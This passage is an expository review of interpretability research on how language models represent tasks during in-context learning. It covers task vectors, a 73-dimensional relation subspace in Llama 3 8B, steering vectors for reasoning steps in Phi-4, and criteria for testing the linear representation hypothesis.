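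When Yan and colleagues replaced the weights with random ones, the predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture of dice. So these networks use the vectors to represent which task they are in.

The vectors of three familiar dice are not enough to predict the rolls of an unfamiliar one, because they span only a plane, while six-sided dice can differ in five independent ways. Yan and colleagues prove that if tasks vary in many more dimensions than the task vectors span, a network cannot predict new tasks accurately from activations close to that span. The proof assumes that the predictions change smoothly with the activations.

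In the experiments, rolls of three common dice made up 90% of the training data, and rolls of a varying number of rare dice made up the rest. The network treated a new die as a mixture of the dice it was trained on when there were few rare dice, but used the frequencies of the rolls so far when there were many. In the second case, it stored those frequencies in directions nearly perpendicular to the task vectors of the common dice.

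They suppressed one set of directions at a time to test whether each set matters. The table shows how much of the benefit of context the network lost each time. A figure above 100% means the network did worse than it did without context.

| Experiment | Task vectors suppressed, common tasks | Task vectors suppressed, new tasks | Other directions suppressed, common tasks | Other directions suppressed, new tasks |
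|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Sequences where each symbol depends on the last | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

This is strong evidence for two separate mechanisms, but only in small networks on synthetic data. Yan and colleagues also observed the activations of 12 pretrained language models with up to 8 billion parameters, without intervening on them. With more examples of a familiar word task, the activations moved closer to that task's vector. When the examples altered the words in an unnatural way, the activations stayed nearly perpendicular to the familiar task vectors. Eleven of the 12 models showed this pattern clearly in their middle layers. This is much weaker evidence than the interventions on the small networks, because vectors in high-dimensional spaces are often nearly perpendicular anyway.

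The definition of a task vector also does not fit some tasks. When a small transformer had to follow a hidden string of balanced brackets, its activations depended on the whole history of brackets. At points that required long-range matching, the task and the last three brackets explained almost none of the variation in the activations. In such a case, the activation never becomes the sum of a task vector and a vector for the latest symbols. Counting fruits may be difficult to transfer for a related reason, though nobody has shown that the causes are the same.

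### About seventy dimensions for 34 relations

Another proposal is that in-context learning finds a point in a small subspace shared by a family of tasks. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, begin with linear regression, where a task is a vector of $d$ coefficients $w$. If all the tasks in a family vary along only $r$ directions, then

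$$w = U\beta$$

where the $r$ columns of $U$ are the same for every task. The learner has to estimate only the $r$ numbers in $\beta$, and under suitable assumptions the main error depends on $r$ rather than $d$. This theory is about regression and does not describe a transformer's internal computation.

They tested the idea in Llama 3 8B on 34 factual relations, such as country to capital. Each prompt contained 12 examples, which were either consistent or corrupted, for instance by shuffling the answers. They extracted the directions in the layer 30 activations that varied most closely with a set of targets, which gave 68–73 directions out of 4,096. They then copied parts of the activation from the consistent prompt into the corrupted prompt with the same query.

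| Part copied | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 0% |
| 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Everything outside the subspace | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole activation | 65.5% | 98.1% |

In another test, they replaced the subspace component with one from a prompt for a different relation. The model followed the new relation in 58.8% of cases. With random subspaces of the same size, or subspaces from unrelated tasks, it did so in at most 3.3%.

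The subspace therefore matters to the output, but it may contain the answer instead of the operation. Layer 30 is the second-to-last layer, well beyond the region where function vectors work, and by then the consistent run has probably computed "Paris". The size of the subspace also suggests this. If the targets had depended only on which of the 34 relations was in use, the method could have found at most 34 directions. It found about 70, so the targets must also have differed between answers.

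The swaps between relations used the same person, place or thing in both prompts, so they do not show whether the subspace component carries the operation or the answer. A swap from a country's official language to its capital, for example, could work by copying the name of the capital. One could instead copy the component from a prompt about the capital of France into a prompt about the official language of Japan. The model should answer "Tokyo" if the component carries the operation and "Paris" if it carries the answer.

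### Adding and subtracting steps of reasoning

Most operations in these studies take one step. Lippl, McGee and colleagues (*AlgoTrace*, 2025) looked for vectors that control the steps of longer reasoning. They call these steps algorithmic primitives. They mainly studied Microsoft's Phi-4 on the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They sorted the model's activations at layer 17 into 50 clusters and labelled each cluster by what the model was writing at the time. One cluster appeared when the model chose the nearest city. To get a vector for a cluster, they averaged the outputs of 35 attention heads over the cluster's tokens.

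Adding the vector for choosing the nearest city raised the share of routes that followed this rule by 56%. Adding the vector for proposing routes raised the number of different routes by 144%. Subtracting the vector for computing a distance made the model less likely to compute one. The size of the effects depended on the vector's strength and the layer.

These figures are the largest effects across several layers and strengths, so they somewhat overstate the typical effect. The vectors were also far from specific; the distance vector, for instance, roughly tripled the number of words about checking results. But some carried over between tasks. Vectors for "first node" and "last node", taken from short examples about paths, each made Phi-4 mention the corresponding city more often midway through its reasoning about a round trip.

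Lippl and colleagues also added two vectors, one for finding the last node of a path and one for choosing the node with the higher reward. The combined task was to find the end node with the highest reward. With the summed vector, Llama 3 8B was nearly as accurate as it was when given examples of the combined task. The method worked in some other models but failed in others, including models from the Phi-4 and Qwen families.

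This sum combines two selections whose order matters, whereas the earlier sums of function vectors combined selecting a word with transforming it. Suppose two end nodes have rewards of 20 and 35, and a middle node has a reward of 90. Finding the end nodes first and then choosing the highest reward leads to the node with 35, but choosing the highest reward first leads to the node with 90, which is not an end node. The sum of the vectors is the same either way, so the order must come from the weights or the rest of the prompt.

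Reasoning in text also reduces what each vector has to carry. The model writes down intermediate results, such as a distance or a candidate route, and can read them later. A vector that starts one step can therefore influence a long solution without representing the whole algorithm.

### When several vectors still count as linear

Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis can accept most of these limits. A task with three parts may have a separate vector for each part, each at a different token, and a family of relations may share a subspace, as the days of the week share a plane. A sum of several vectors is still linear. The claim that the second part of a task has its own vector at the preceding comma is also specific enough to test.

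The reply makes the hypothesis impossible to refute if researchers may choose the number of vectors, the tokens and the layers after seeing the results. Copying every activation from one run into another reproduces the first run exactly in any network, and the average activations for 34 operations always fit into 34 dimensions, so neither result is evidence for the hypothesis. The weak form of the hypothesis, which claims only that some features are linear, is also impossible to refute.

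Copying even a small subspace chosen in advance can give a misleading result. The network for "hot" and "cold" without a tag repeated a new word if the example words $a$ and $b$ were equal and gave its antonym if they differed. Copying $a$ and $b$ from an antonym prompt into a repetition prompt would make the network give the antonym of any word, while copying everything else would not change the operation. This would resemble the result that Tang and colleagues found. However, no direction in this network stands for "antonym", because the two-dimensional subspace contains only the example words and the operation depends on their product.

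Averaging can distinguish these cases. The antonym pairs in the small network are (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), which average to (0, 0). The repetition pairs, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), have the same average, so averaging over prompts erases the operation. Many function vectors still work even though they are also averages over prompts.

The hypothesis is therefore testable if it specifies in advance how many vectors an operation has and where they are, and predicts that their averages will select the operation for new inputs. A claim about a shared subspace should also cover more operations than the subspace has dimensions, including some not used to find it. Antonyms in GPT-J meet the first standard with a single vector. The two counting tasks in Gemma 3 have not met it, at least with one vector at one layer. A 73-dimensional subspace for 34 relations does not meet the second standard because it has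 more dimensions than relations.
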